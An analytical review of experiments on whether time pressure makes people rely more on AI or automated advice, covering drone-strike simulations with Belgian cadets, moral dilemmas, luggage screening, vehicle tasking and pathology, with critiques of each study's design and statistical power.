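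With 53 participants, the study could have detected a large effect of the deadline but might well have missed a modest one. The deadline may also have been too mild. The researchers estimate that reading the proposed action takes about 6.5 seconds on average, and although that left only around a second and a half to decide, the students had already read the scenario and could begin thinking about it before the clock started. A drone operator who first sees the figures and the recommendation within the deadline has less time to think.

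### Dilemmas with one to three seconds

Shorter deadlines seem to worsen decisions more. Yahoodik, Samuel and Yamani (2021), in *Ethical Decision Making Under Time Pressure*, showed 61 people videos of a simulated automated vehicle driving in the right-hand lane. Participants had to intervene if they thought it should move to the left. Five pedestrians appeared in one of the two lanes one, two or three seconds before impact, and half the time a single pedestrian appeared in the other. People generally avoided the group of five, but they were more likely to steer into it when they had only one second.

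This is probably not a moral preference, since hardly anyone thinks it better to kill five people than one. It may be a reflex to avoid whatever is straight ahead. In a small follow-up, *Ethics or Self Preservation*, Kaul (2021) replaced the pedestrians with bollards and analysed the responses of 19 people. When one bollard stood ahead and five in the other lane, participants changed lanes 89% of the time with one second left, but only 36% of the time with two or three seconds. Kaul suggests that hurried people respond more randomly, but random responses would be close to 50%, so 89% fits a reflex better. The overall effect of the deadline wasn't significant in this sample, so the figures are only suggestive.

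People may also fail to see the alternative in time. In a driving simulator study, *Ethical decision making behind the wheel*, Samuel, Yahoodik and colleagues (2020) found that drivers who were short of time looked less often at the left and right sides of crosswalks. *Decision Making in Driving Moral Dilemmas* likewise lists limited processing of the surroundings, along with steering reflexes, as possible reasons for the low share of utilitarian choices in earlier simulator studies. This is evidence for crowding out in the broad sense that hurried people decide using only part of the information. It doesn't show that they would miss the advice, since a large "attack" in the middle of a screen may be easy to notice even in a hurry.

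The vehicle gave no recommendation, but by default it stayed in its lane. Participants with one second left in some cases overrode this default when they should have left it alone. A longer deadline may make the default more attractive. In a thesis on car-accident dilemmas, Miles found that a seven-second limit made people 1.32 times more likely to stay in their lane.

Outside traffic, too, time pressure can make moral decisions less sensitive to the facts. *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment* (2024) used a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate and can then punish each other. Hurried players used punishment less for its moral purpose and were more inclined to punish regardless of what had happened in the game. An operator affected in the same way would give less weight to the facts of the case when deciding whether to attack, with or without AI advice.

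### Dilemmas in a drone simulator

*Trolley dilemma in the sky* (Christen, Narvaez and colleagues, 2021) used a scenario closer to a strike decision than dilemmas about trolleys or pedestrians. It tested 144 civilian students and 75 cadets at the US Air Force Academy on a simulated remotely piloted aircraft. Participants used a joystick to fly the aircraft towards five suspected terrorists. Once a missile was on its way, they received a message that the five were friendly soldiers. They had ten seconds to redirect the missile to a place where it would kill one person instead. That person was a fellow soldier in the first dilemma, a commander in the next and a family member in the last. Other participants faced the same choices in a firefighting mission, with missiles full of water.

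Most people redirected the missile when the single victim was a peer, and fewer did so as the victim became more important to them. Cadets and civilians behaved similarly. Civilians were much more reluctant to sacrifice a family member in the military mission than in the firefighting one, even though the numbers of lives were the same. This is a reason to be cautious about applying results from trolley problems to military strikes, or results from luggage screening to either.

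Every participant had ten seconds, so the experiment did not test the effect of a shorter deadline. But those who redirected the missile took longer when the single victim was a family member than when it was a peer, which the researchers interpret as a sign of emotional conflict. With a shorter deadline, more people would presumably run out of time in the hard cases than in the easy ones.

Participants who didn't want to redirect the missile only had to let the clock run out, but the same thing happened if they couldn't decide. The researchers couldn't distinguish the two, so some of the apparent refusals to sacrifice a family member may have been hesitation. A four-second limit would make this problem worse unless both choices required a key press.

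Nobody in these studies received advice, so their results cannot be used to distinguish between the six mechanisms. The table below lists each mechanism's prediction and a result that would favour that mechanism.

| Mechanism | Reliance under a shorter deadline | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Rises | The rise is larger when people have other tasks |
| Fast thinking | Rises if the advice is the easiest cue | The rise persists without other tasks and shrinks when people must answer before seeing the advice |
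| Cost of checking | Rises for moderately reliable advice | The rise disappears when people believe the advice is almost always right |
| Crowding out | Falls | Decisions resemble those made without AI, especially when the advice is long or late |
| Felt responsibility | Rises if the deadline makes people feel less responsible | Making people answerable beforehand reduces the rise |
| Firm moral rules | Stays low | People refuse to attack civilians equally often with either deadline, whatever the AI recommends |

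## Belgian cadets deciding on drone strikes in 4 or 15 seconds

Based on earlier studies of luggage screening and of assigning unmanned vehicles, Salatino and colleagues expected soldiers in a hurry to rely more on AI advice, even in moral decisions. They also expected soldiers to feel less responsible for a decision when an AI had advised them. They tested both predictions on cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels and published the results in a 2025 conference paper. *Split-Second Decisions* followed as a preprint.

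In the conference paper, the team took lower responsibility ratings under the short deadline as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to overreliance. In the preprint, however, they concluded that time pressure did not make people follow wrong advice more often.

### The task and its scenarios

The 36 participants in the conference paper's study were 26 years old on average, and nine were women. Each played a drone pilot who had to choose whether to attack a group of enemies or hold fire. In moral trials, an attack would eliminate enemies but was likely to harm civilians or infrastructure, while holding fire could cost allied troops. In attack trials, enemies were present and an attack put no civilians or infrastructure at risk. In no-attack trials, either there were no enemies or the risk exceeded the military benefit.

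Every participant made decisions under both deadlines, with and without AI advice. Each of these four combinations had 15 trials of each type, for a total of 180 decisions per person. After pressing a button, the participant saw an image of the outcome. Both attacking and holding fire could turn out well or badly. The participant then rated how responsible they felt for the decision, from −100 to 100.

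The outcome images make the ratings harder to interpret, because people may claim more responsibility for a success than for a failure. Salatino and colleagues do not explain what determined whether participants saw a good or bad outcome. If it was random, the images only added noise. But if it depended on whether the decision was right, hurried participants may have seen more failures, and their lower ratings could be a reaction to that. Participants may also have learned from the images how far to trust the AI.

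To make the moral trials, the team first combined several features into 128 situations, which the supplement to *Split-Second Decisions* describes:

- **Target:** its importance was tactical, operational or strategic.
- **Civilian infrastructure:** the risk of damage ran from 0 to 100%, and the value of what might be damaged was low, medium or high.
- **Civilian casualties:** the risk again ran from 0 to 100%, and the number from one to more than 100.
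- **Allied losses:** the risk ran from 0 to 100%.
- **Critical consequences:** some followed from acting and others from not acting.

The team kept 15 of the 55 situations that officers judged morally demanding, choosing those in which at least one of five other officers would attack. Participants in the main experiment did not know what the officers had decided.

Officers chose to attack 20% of the time, while participants in the conference paper attacked in about 60% of moral trials. If both papers used the same 15 scenarios, which seems likely, the participants may have attacked three times as often as the officers. But the 20% could also refer to all 55 situations, which would mean 55 attacks in 275 decisions. If all of those attacks fell within the 15 scenarios that the team kept, officers would have attacked 73% of the time in them, more often than the participants did. So the published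 figures don't establish whether the participants were more or less aggressive than experienced officers.

Each participant probably saw every scenario four times, because there were only 15 moral scenarios and four combinations of deadline and advice. Using identical cases makes the comparison fair, but it also lets participants remember and repeat their earlier choices, which would hide some of the influence of the deadline and the AI. The order of the conditions therefore matters, and the conference paper does not report it.

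### Attacks and felt responsibility

The conference paper contains these averages:

| Measure | Condition | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Attack trials | 95.8% |
| Attacks | No-attack trials | 1.82% |
| Attacks | Moral trials | 60.25% |
| Felt responsibility | Without AI | 75.22 |
| Felt responsibility | With AI | 69.11 |
| Felt responsibility | 15 seconds | 73.26 |
| Felt responsibility | 4 seconds | 70.82 |
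| Felt responsibility, moral trials only | 15 seconds | 73.82 |
| Felt responsibility, moral trials only | 4 seconds | 70.28 |

The attack rates confirm that the cadets found the clear trials unambiguous. Salatino and colleagues interpret the lower attack rate in moral trials as a sign of more careful decisions, but random choices would also produce a rate between the two extremes.

The reported attack rates are not broken down by deadline. The team analysed trial type, deadline and AI advice, but for attacks it reports only the effect of trial type. The other effects were presumably not significant, because the team reports the significant ones for responsibility. But a reader can't tell whether the deadline changed the attack rate by half a percentage point or by five. The rates also combine trials in which the AI recommended attack with any in which it recommended restraint, so the advice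 could have had strong effects in both directions that cancelled out.

The effects on responsibility were statistically significant but small. AI advice lowered ratings by 6.1 points on a 200-point scale, and the short deadline lowered them by 2.4. The test statistics imply 95% confidence intervals of roughly 2.4 to 9.9 points for the AI and 0.6 to 4.3 for the deadline. In their earlier drone study, *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino and colleagues found a much larger drop, from 84 without assistance to 59 when the system recommended a decision. Participants in that study rated their responsibility once after each block of 45 trials, not after every decision. Perhaps people report a bigger loss of responsibility when they rate a whole block of decisions made with a machine than when they rate a decision they have just made.

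The deadline lowered felt responsibility by 3.5 points in moral trials and, as the overall averages imply, by about 1.9 points in clear trials. Salatino and colleagues suggest that moral dilemmas demand more thought, which makes people more sensitive to time pressure. That is plausible, though the two drops differ by less than two points.

The conference paper also treats the lower responsibility ratings under the short deadline as support for the hypothesis that time pressure overloads people and can make them rely too much on automation. This is harder to accept, because the averages for both deadlines include the trials without AI. In those trials, participants with four seconds may have felt less responsible simply because they had no time to think, and they had no advice to over-rely on. To support the hypothesis, the data would have to show that AI advice lowered felt responsibility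 more with four seconds than with fifteen, and the conference paper reports no such interaction. Even if it did, the result would concern how responsible people felt, and they might still have made the same decisions.

### Eight people missing from the analysis of attacks

The published statistics imply that the analysis of attacks covers 28 people, not 36. In a comparison of three trial types, a sample of *n* people gives 2 and 2 × (*n* − 1) degrees of freedom, which statisticians use to judge how unusual a result is. A standard correction shrinks both numbers by the same factor, so dividing the second by the first still gives *n* − 1. The conference paper reports 1.02 and 27.68, which gives about 27, and therefore 28 people. For responsibility, the degrees of freedom are 1 and 33, which means 34 people.

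Salatino and colleagues do not explain the difference. But in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, the same team kept, for each measure, only people within 2.5 standard deviations of the average. The same calculation for that study gives 27 of 31 people in the analysis of attacks and all 31 in the analysis of time estimates. A similar rule would explain the pattern in the later paper too.

Dropping outliers, a common and often harmless practice, could in this task remove the people who matter most. Nearly everyone attacks in about 96% of attack trials and 2% of no-attack trials, so someone who kept following plainly wrong advice would be far from both averages and might be excluded. This could have happened only if the AI in the conference paper was sometimes wrong, which the paper doesn't mention. Reporting the results with and without the eight people would show whether excluding them changed the findings.

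### What had to fit into four seconds

Participants had 4 or 15 seconds "to make a decision", and they saw the AI's recommendation after reviewing the scenario but before making their final choice. The meaning of the experiment depends on when the clock started, which Salatino and colleagues do not specify.

If the 4-second countdown started when the scenario appeared, a participant reading at a typical four words a second could get through only about sixteen words. The risks to civilians, infrastructure and allies would use up most of those. If the AI's recommendation came after them, the participant would have almost no time to consider it. The deadline might then fail to increase reliance on the advice because hurried participants hardly took it in.

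If participants instead read the scenario at their own pace and the clock started with the recommendation, four seconds would be plenty of time to read "attack" and press a key. Most people would already have made up their minds, so the task would resemble a two-stage design in which nobody recorded the first answer. We could then learn little from the experiment about an operator who has to understand the situation and decide within the same few seconds. Del Popolo Cristaldi and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their study of sacrificial dilemmas by stating that their eight seconds included reading the proposed action.

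Response times from the earlier drone task give a rough idea of how tight the deadline was, though that task used a grid of coloured squares, which is quicker to take in than a set of risk estimates. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino and colleagues allowed 15 seconds, and cadets took 4.6 seconds on average in moral trials. They took 2.3 seconds when an enemy was present and no allies were at risk, and 2.8 seconds when there was no enemy.

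A four-second limit would probably cut many moral decisions short but leave enough time for most clear ones. Plainly wrong advice can occur only in clear trials, because the moral trials have no agreed answer. The deadline may therefore have put the least pressure on people in the trials that researchers use to measure overreliance. Researchers could avoid this by setting a separate limit for each type of trial, for instance two-thirds of the time that people normally take.

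### When the AI was obviously wrong

For *Split-Second Decisions*, the team made some of the AI's suggestions obviously wrong, such as attacking where no enemies are present. The abstract reports that people were more likely to make a wrong or morally questionable choice when the AI recommended it. The short deadline did not make this more common, and it did not significantly change moral decisions by itself. The team concludes that moral decision-making is "more robust to cognitive constraints than previously thought".

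This is a much better test than the conference paper because it compares errors after wrong advice with errors people make alone, under both deadlines. The finding that AI advice led people into errors is also important in its own right, because the participants had military training and the right answers were supposed to be obvious. If the finding holds at fifteen seconds as well as at four, a longer review time would not have protected them.

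The abstract and the supplement give no figures for these effects, no error rates and no count of wrong recommendations, so the strength of the influence is unknown. They also do not explain how the team decided that advice in a moral trial was "questionable". The team could have used the officers' majority view as the standard, but these cases were meant to be ones on which officers disagreed.

It is also unclear whether the preprint describes a new experiment. In both papers, cadets and officers play drone operators with the same combinations of advice and deadline, but the abstract and supplement give no sample size. If the 36 participants are the same people, the papers report the same experiment, and the drop in felt responsibility in both should be counted as one result.

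No journal version that would answer these questions seems to have appeared. The Royal Military Academy's online list of Salatino's publications did not include one in August 2026, but the list is incomplete. *Exploring human-autonomous interactions*, a May 2026 editorial by Lo Bue, Prével and Salatino, cites the conference paper but not the preprint.

If the participants and trials are the same, the conference paper's attack rates limit how often people could have followed wrong advice. Each person had 60 attack trials across the four conditions and wrongly held fire in 4.2% of them, or about 2.5 trials. If the AI gave wrong advice in six of the 60, people followed the wrong advice to hold fire at most 42% of the time, which assumes that every mistake happened in those six trials. In the 60 no-attack trials they made about 1.1 mistakes, so with six wrong recommendations they followed wrong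 advice to attack at most 18% of the time. Six is a guess, and both limits would double if there were only three wrong recommendations of each type. The limits also exclude anyone the team removed as an outlier. Still, the calculation suggests that participants were fairly resistant to advice to launch a plainly unjustified strike.

### How large an effect 36 people could reveal

Whether the result shows robustness depends on how small an effect the experiment could have detected. The effect here is a difference of differences, which is the increase in error rate from wrong advice at four seconds minus the increase at fifteen. Every participant worked under all the conditions, so researchers can calculate this difference for each person and test whether the average differs from zero. Experiments are usually expected to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level.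 With 36 people, this experiment meets that standard only if the average difference is at least 0.48 times the standard deviation of the individual differences. With 28 people, the average must be at least 0.55 times the standard deviation.

Converting this to percentage points requires an estimate of how much the individual changes vary. If each participant received six wrong recommendations under each deadline and followed about 15% of them, one extra mistake would raise a person's error rate by 17 points. Chance alone would give the individual changes a standard deviation of about 20 points, and real differences between people would increase it further.

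| People in the analysis | Smallest reliably detectable change, standard deviation of 20 points | Standard deviation of 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 10 points | 14 points |
| 28 | 11 points | 16 points |

An experiment of this size would therefore probably detect the effect if haste raised the rate of following wrong advice from 15% to somewhere between 25% and 31%, but it would probably miss a rise to 20%. Even in the more favourable case, with 36 people and a standard deviation of 20 points, it would miss a five-point rise about seven times in ten. A rise of that size would matter a great deal to an army that reviews thousands of recommendations.

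Salatino and colleagues calculated that 28 people would give them an 80% chance of detecting a small-to-medium effect in *Fire! Do Not Fire!*. They don't specify which effect they had in mind or how closely they expected each person's scores to agree across conditions, and the calculation depends on both. A sample large enough to compare three levels of assistance may well be too small to show whether a deadline changes the effect of advice.

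A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no effect, and they may be equally compatible with a harmful one. Suppose the 36 participants followed wrong advice 2 percentage points more often under the short deadline, after subtracting the errors they made alone. With a standard deviation of 20 points, the 95% confidence interval would run from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 9. A researcher could therefore reject neither zero effect nor a rise of 8 points.

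To show robustness, researchers would need an equivalence test, in which they first decide the largest change that is too small to matter and then show that the data rule out anything larger. With a limit of 5 points, the same standard deviation and no real effect, they would need about 140 people for an 80% chance of success. Alternatively, they could give each participant more wrong recommendations, which would make the individual error rates less noisy. But people who often catch an AI system making obvious mistakes will soon stop following its advice.

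The word "robust" also implies a comparison. If moral decisions are less affected by time pressure than other decisions, the same deadline should make the same participants rely more on advice in non-moral decisions. Without that comparison, the lack of an effect might have little to do with morality. The deadline may have left enough time in the clear trials, or participants may have coped because they had only one screen to watch and no other work.

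The team's conclusion may still be right. An experiment with 36 people would probably have revealed a very large effect, so the result counts against the strongest version of the worry, that people with seconds to decide simply do what the machine recommends. It also fits Rehren's finding that deadlines barely change moral judgments when nobody gives advice. AI advice seems to have led some people into plain errors, and any extra harm from the deadline was probably not very large.

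### Felt responsibility when the AI is wrong

According to the abstract of *Split-Second Decisions*, participants felt less responsible when they worked with the AI, especially under the short deadline. If so, this counts somewhat against the theory that deadlines increase reliance by giving people an excuse, because participants did not follow wrong advice more often when they had less time. But the experiment may have measured responsibility more precisely than reliance on wrong advice, since participants rated their responsibility after every decision and only some trials contained wrong advice.

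According to the abstract, participants also "appear to recalibrate their sense of responsibility" when the AI makes a mistake. Presumably they felt more responsible in those trials, although the abstract does not give the direction. Participants who overruled the bad advice would have good reason to regard the decision as their own, while those who followed it and saw a bad outcome may have felt guilty. A rise in the first group would suggest that people take charge when the system fails, but a rise in the second would only show that they regret trusting it. Separate responsibility ratings for the two groups would distinguish these explanations.

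A larger experiment with a civilian drone also measured how responsible people felt after the AI had failed. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) asked 274 people to supervise an autonomous delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of its flight. Thirty seconds into a video, a sound signalled a critical situation, such as bad weather. Ten seconds later the video stopped, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

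An AI system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one action available. *Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, explains that the wrong options left available were the ones people in a previous study had chosen most often, which kept them tempting.

The correct action was available in the first nine rounds, but in the tenth, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" from 1 to 7. Those whom the AI had left with only one action felt much less responsible than everyone else. They also felt that they had done less to cause the crash and had understood less about it. There was no significant difference between participants with two, four and six actions, so the AI could remove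 most of the options without making people feel less responsible, as long as they still had a choice.

When the AI failed, some of the drone supervisors felt less responsible, whereas the Belgian participants apparently felt more responsible. This is probably because they had different options. The Belgian participants could always reject the recommendation, so they were more like the supervisors with two or more actions. The supervisors with one action could formally refuse it, but refusing would not have saved the drone, and they refused in only 22 of roughly 700 decisions. Both results are consistent with the idea that people accept responsibility for an AI system's mistake if they believe they had a real alternative.

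However, the drone-supervision study can't confirm the Belgian finding. Participants rated their responsibility only once, after the final crash, so there is no rating from a round in which the AI was right. No group worked entirely without the system, and everyone had the same seven seconds. The participants came from an online panel, and Faas and colleagues acknowledge that the participants' lack of expertise may have affected how responsible they felt. A crashed delivery drone is also much less serious than a strike that kills civilians.

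Faas and colleagues' sample was large enough for its purpose. They calculated in advance that they needed 271 people for a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference between the four groups. The Belgian team could use fewer people because each participant experienced every condition, but it was also looking for a subtler effect.

The last round of the drone experiment also shows that felt responsibility can be an unreliable guide to actual control. Nobody could have saved the drone, but people with several actions to choose from still felt more responsible than people with one, presumably because they assumed that another choice would have worked. An officer with four seconds and a "reject" button may make the same assumption, and could accept full responsibility for a strike without having had enough time to find out that the recommendation was wrong.

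## Deadlines and automated aids in luggage screening, vehicle tasking and strike planning

The luggage and vehicle experiments that Salatino and colleagues cited support their prediction less well than the citation suggests. The experiments show that people with less time do the task worse, but they mostly do not show that people rely more on the advice. Older studies of target detection support the prediction better, and so do two recent studies, with some reservations.

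None of these tasks involves a moral conflict. Most of the aids were also simulated, and the researchers set how often they gave wrong advice.

### Finding targets with a simulated drone

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people look for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. They varied how much time people had and how reliable the aid was. People with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't.

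*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) summarises another 2009 experiment by Rice and Keller, in which people using a highly reliable aid did better under time pressure. Those with enough time tended to ignore the aid and did worse than the aid alone, while those who were hurried followed its advice and matched or outperformed the aid alone.

For yes-or-no decisions, the arithmetic is simple:

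Accuracy of person and aid = accuracy of the aid + share of cases rightly overruled − share of cases wrongly overruled

Suppose an aid is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an operator overrules it in 12, rightly in 5 and wrongly in 7. Together they get 88 cases right. If a deadline stops the operator from overruling the aid, the total rises to 90, even though five mistakes the operator would have caught now go through. In luggage screening, that is a small gain. In strike planning, whether it is a gain depends on the kind of mistake, since five attacks on civilians are worse than seven missed chances to hit a target that could have waited.

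The 2013 follow-up varied how hard the targets were to find. Under time pressure, going along with the aid helped less when the targets were easy to find. People who can see the answer for themselves gain little from advice. The clear trials in the Belgian experiment were easy in the same way.

### Screening luggage in 4.5 or 9 seconds

Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, tested whether time pressure would also bring people closer to the aid's performance in luggage screening. Participants inspected X-ray images alone, with a highly reliable aid or with a less reliable one, and everyone worked under both time limits. The aid gave its advice before participants inspected the image in the first experiment, and between their inspection and final decision in the second.

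The short limit lowered performance with or without an aid when the advice came first, but it hurt only the people working alone when the advice came second. Advice that arrived after a hurried look apparently made up for some of what people had missed. They may have used it more because they were less sure of themselves, but if so, the extra use protected their performance.

Time pressure did not improve overall performance in either experiment, and people using the aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. By the arithmetic above, they overruled the aid wrongly more often than rightly. This suggests they relied on it too little overall, although the same people can also accept some of its mistakes.

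Later papers cite this study for opposite conclusions. Salatino and colleagues write that participants agreed with many incorrect recommendations, and count the study as evidence that time pressure may increase overreliance. Agreement with wrong advice shows an effect of the deadline only if people agreed with more of it at 4.5 seconds than at 9. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as a case of reduced reliance when time is short. Rieger and Manzey themselves conclude more narrowly that time pressure makes decisions worse, and that an aid can soften this effect only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment.

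### How much of the bag people checked

In a related experiment, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021) gave 21 novices five seconds per bag and another 24 ten seconds. After a glimpse of the whole image, participants had to uncover it piece by piece with the mouse, which let the researchers measure directly how much they searched. Each person judged 240 bags, half of them with an aid that was right 85% of the time. In every 60 aided bags, the aid raised eight false alarms and missed one gun or knife.

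| | 5 seconds | 10 seconds | Without aid | With aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 83.7% | 90.4% | 88.3% | 86.3% |
| Response criterion (lower = readier to report a weapon) | −0.05 | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.20 |

The aid made people slightly less accurate, because they were better at the task than it was. It also made them more willing to report a weapon, as one would expect if they were following an aid that raised many false alarms. If time pressure had increased reliance, the aid should have increased this willingness more with a five-second deadline than with a ten-second one. The researchers found no such difference on any measure, though with 45 people they could have missed a modest one.

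The short deadline shifted the criterion the other way, towards reporting no weapon. Part of this shift may be an artefact, because late answers counted as "no weapon". One participant in the five-second group never pressed the "no weapon" key and let the time run out instead.

When people had the aid, they stopped searching bags without a weapon sooner and uncovered less of the image than when they worked alone. So they relied on the aid to some extent, but the five-second group didn't rely on it measurably more than the ten-second group.

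Rieger and colleagues offer two explanations for why their result differs from those of Rice's group. The first is that the earlier studies used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. The second is that the luggage aid was only moderately reliable and the task fairly easy, so it made sense not to depend on the aid too much. The second explanation fits the ten-second group better than the hurried group. Hurried participants were worse than the aid at telling dangerous bags from safe ones (a sensitivity score of 1.96, against 2.59 for the aid). They would probably have done slightly better by deferring to it, but they didn't defer to it more than the ten-second group did.

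A later pair of experiments comes closer to the expected result. In Rieger and Manzey's *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, published in 2024, participants searched for letters in a simulated medical image, alone or with a highly reliable aid. The short deadline made people perform worse when they worked alone but not when they had the aid. They searched less of the image under time pressure and when they had the aid, which Rieger and Manzey take as a sign that people followed the advice without checking it thoroughly.

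That reading is reasonable, though people with less time will search less whatever they think of the advice. Person and aid together still did worse than the aid alone under both deadlines, so even hurried people were overruling some good advice.

### Choosing a vehicle in 12 or 25 seconds

The other study behind the Belgian prediction, Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* (2024), used a military task in which participants had to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for each mission. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft describe the task in detail in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). Two vehicles appear on a map, each with figures for how long it will take to arrive, how easily others can detect it and how much fuel it will use. The importance of each figure depends on the mission, and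 conditions along the route can change the figures. An aid called the Recommender weighs these factors and proposes one vehicle as Plan A. The participant accepts Plan A or chooses Plan B.

With 12 seconds instead of 25, participants used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Salatino and colleagues add that participants detected fewer of the aid's errors, and treat this as a sign of overreliance. But hurried people may also detect fewer errors because they judge worse, as these invented figures illustrate.

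| | 25 seconds | 12 seconds, worse judgment | 12 seconds, more deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts right advice | 85% | 75% | 92% |
| Rejects wrong advice | 60% | 45% | 45% |

People detect wrong advice less often whether they are confused or deferring. How often they accept *right* advice distinguishes the two, because it falls with confusion and rises with deference. Tatasciore and Loft report a fall in accuracy, meaning that people became worse at telling right advice from wrong. That points to worse judgment, perhaps with some extra deference. The experiment also had no missions without advice for comparison.

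### Whether showing the aid's reasoning helps

Tatasciore and Loft mainly asked whether *transparency*, here meaning showing the reasoning behind the advice, would offset the effects of the deadline. In the low-transparency version, the screen shows how the Recommender has weighted time, discoverability and fuel. The high-transparency version also shows which vehicle the Recommender rates better on each factor, with bar graphs of how it calculated the scores. For example, if the Recommender has not accounted for rain on the route, the rain symbol is missing from the graph, and an attentive participant can spot the mistake.

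High transparency made people's use of the advice more accurate and increased their trust in the system, but it did not reduce the harm done by the short deadline. Tatasciore and Loft suggest that time pressure affects how people process the additional information, which fits the idea that a hurried person has no time to read an explanation.

Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, pooled six experiments that used this task. Even without a tight deadline, the extra information from high transparency made people accept right advice more often but did not make them better at rejecting wrong advice. It also increased their general tendency to agree. An officer reviewing strikes most needs to catch wrong recommendations, which is where these explanations helped least.

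In their own two experiments, the same researchers let participants choose how much of the reasoning to see. Participants asked for the full version on only 41% of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult, and seeing it didn't improve their decisions. They also didn't ask for it more often when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. This counts a little against the idea that people check more when the stakes are higher. However, Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an earlier study, with a similar task and the same kind of bonus, in which higher stakes did lead people to verify more and to reject more wrong advice. A student's bonus of up to 30 Australian dollars is also a weak proxy for the stakes when lives are at risk.

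Showing users how confident the system is has not solved the problem either. In 2024, Tatasciore and colleagues tested 131 students, about half of whom saw each piece of the Recommender's advice labelled "somewhat" or "highly" confident. These students rejected more wrong advice when it was labelled "somewhat" confident, but they also rejected more right advice, and the labels brought no overall improvement.

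Removing the recommendation and leaving only the supporting information might make people think for themselves. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, found signs that people did examine the information more closely without a recommendation. But more information improved their decisions only when it came with a recommendation.

### Planning missile strikes

*Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, 2009) comes closest to military targeting, at least in subject matter. The researchers analysed data from 16 people, mostly students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had to assign Tomahawk missiles to missions. Each missile needed the right navigation equipment and warhead for its mission, and participants were also supposed to favour high-priority missions and missiles likely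 to hit. They could match missiles to missions by hand or use an automated planner. The planner always followed the equipment and warhead rules, but its plans were usually not the best possible.

Participants each planned two strikes, with five minutes per strike. In the high-pressure one, new orders reversed the missions' order of priority after three and a half minutes, leaving participants ninety seconds to plan again.

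Participants called on the planner more in the high-pressure strike, where the odds of making more calls roughly doubled (95% confidence interval 1.16 to 3.42). The number of calls did not differ significantly during the first three and a half minutes, when the two strikes were alike. Overall performance did not differ significantly either.

The researchers conclude that time pressure increased the use of automation, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the new orders. A participant whose plan has just become obsolete has a reason to ask for another, even with an hour left. To isolate the deadline's effect, the experiment would have needed a group that got the same new orders with plenty of time to respond.

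Participants could also use the planner without over-relying on it, since they chose when to ask for a plan and could change it afterwards. The participant with the best score in the high-pressure strike trusted the planner and used it after the new orders came in, which left time to improve the plan by changing the assignment of a pair of missiles.

Several other participants said afterwards that they should have used the planner once the orders changed, but had been under too much pressure to think of it. Some had refused to use it from the start because they didn't know the algorithm and thought they could do better by hand, and the researchers had the impression that these people coped worst with the change. So time pressure seems to have kept some participants from using automation, even in the experiment that people cite as evidence that it increases use.

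Boussemart and colleagues also looked for changes in strategy by counting three common sequences of mouse actions that together made up about 85% of what participants did. They found no significant differences, even though one of the sequences included a call to the planner and such calls had become more common. This suggests that the method was too coarse, or the sample too small, to detect a real change.

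Here too, a later paper cites the study for more than it found. *UAV Reliability and Time Pressure Effects on Performance and Workload* (Liu and colleagues, 2017) cites it as showing that time pressure causes operators to fall back on coping processes, such as working faster or leaving information out. Boussemart and colleagues describe those processes in their review of earlier work, but their experiment did not demonstrate them.

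### Picture puzzles and tumour cells

Two recent studies give the expectation more support. For the master's thesis *Investigating the Temporal Aspects of AI Explanations*, Greinecker (2025) gave 239 people *Where's Waldo?* puzzles with an AI suggestion about whether Waldo was in the picture. Half of the decisions had a time limit. Under the limit, people answered correctly less often, followed the suggestions more often and trusted them more.

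With yes-or-no answers, agreement can rise while accuracy falls only if people agree with more wrong suggestions, provided that the suggestions were equally reliable with and without the time limit and few people ran out of time. Carelessness alone would normally have lowered agreement, because people would also have missed or rejected more of the good suggestions, while following only more of the good suggestions would have raised accuracy. However, hurried people who haven't found Waldo may also tend to answer "not there", which would look like compliance whenever the AI suggested the same.

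Some participants also saw mock-up visual explanations. These increased compliance, including with incorrect suggestions that Waldo was absent, but did not increase the number of correct answers. The pooled result from the vehicle task was similar.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology professionals, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later the same people repeated the task with estimates from a working AI system on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

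| | No countdown | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Right judgments overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 (7%) | 19 of 280 (7%) |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 = none, 1 = full) | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |

In the first row, a judgment counts as right if it falls on the correct side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells for one kind of DNA test. By this measure, which is close to overreliance as defined here, the countdown made no difference. The AI made experts' estimates more accurate on average, but at the 25% threshold it led them to correct 29 wrong judgments and abandon 38 right ones.

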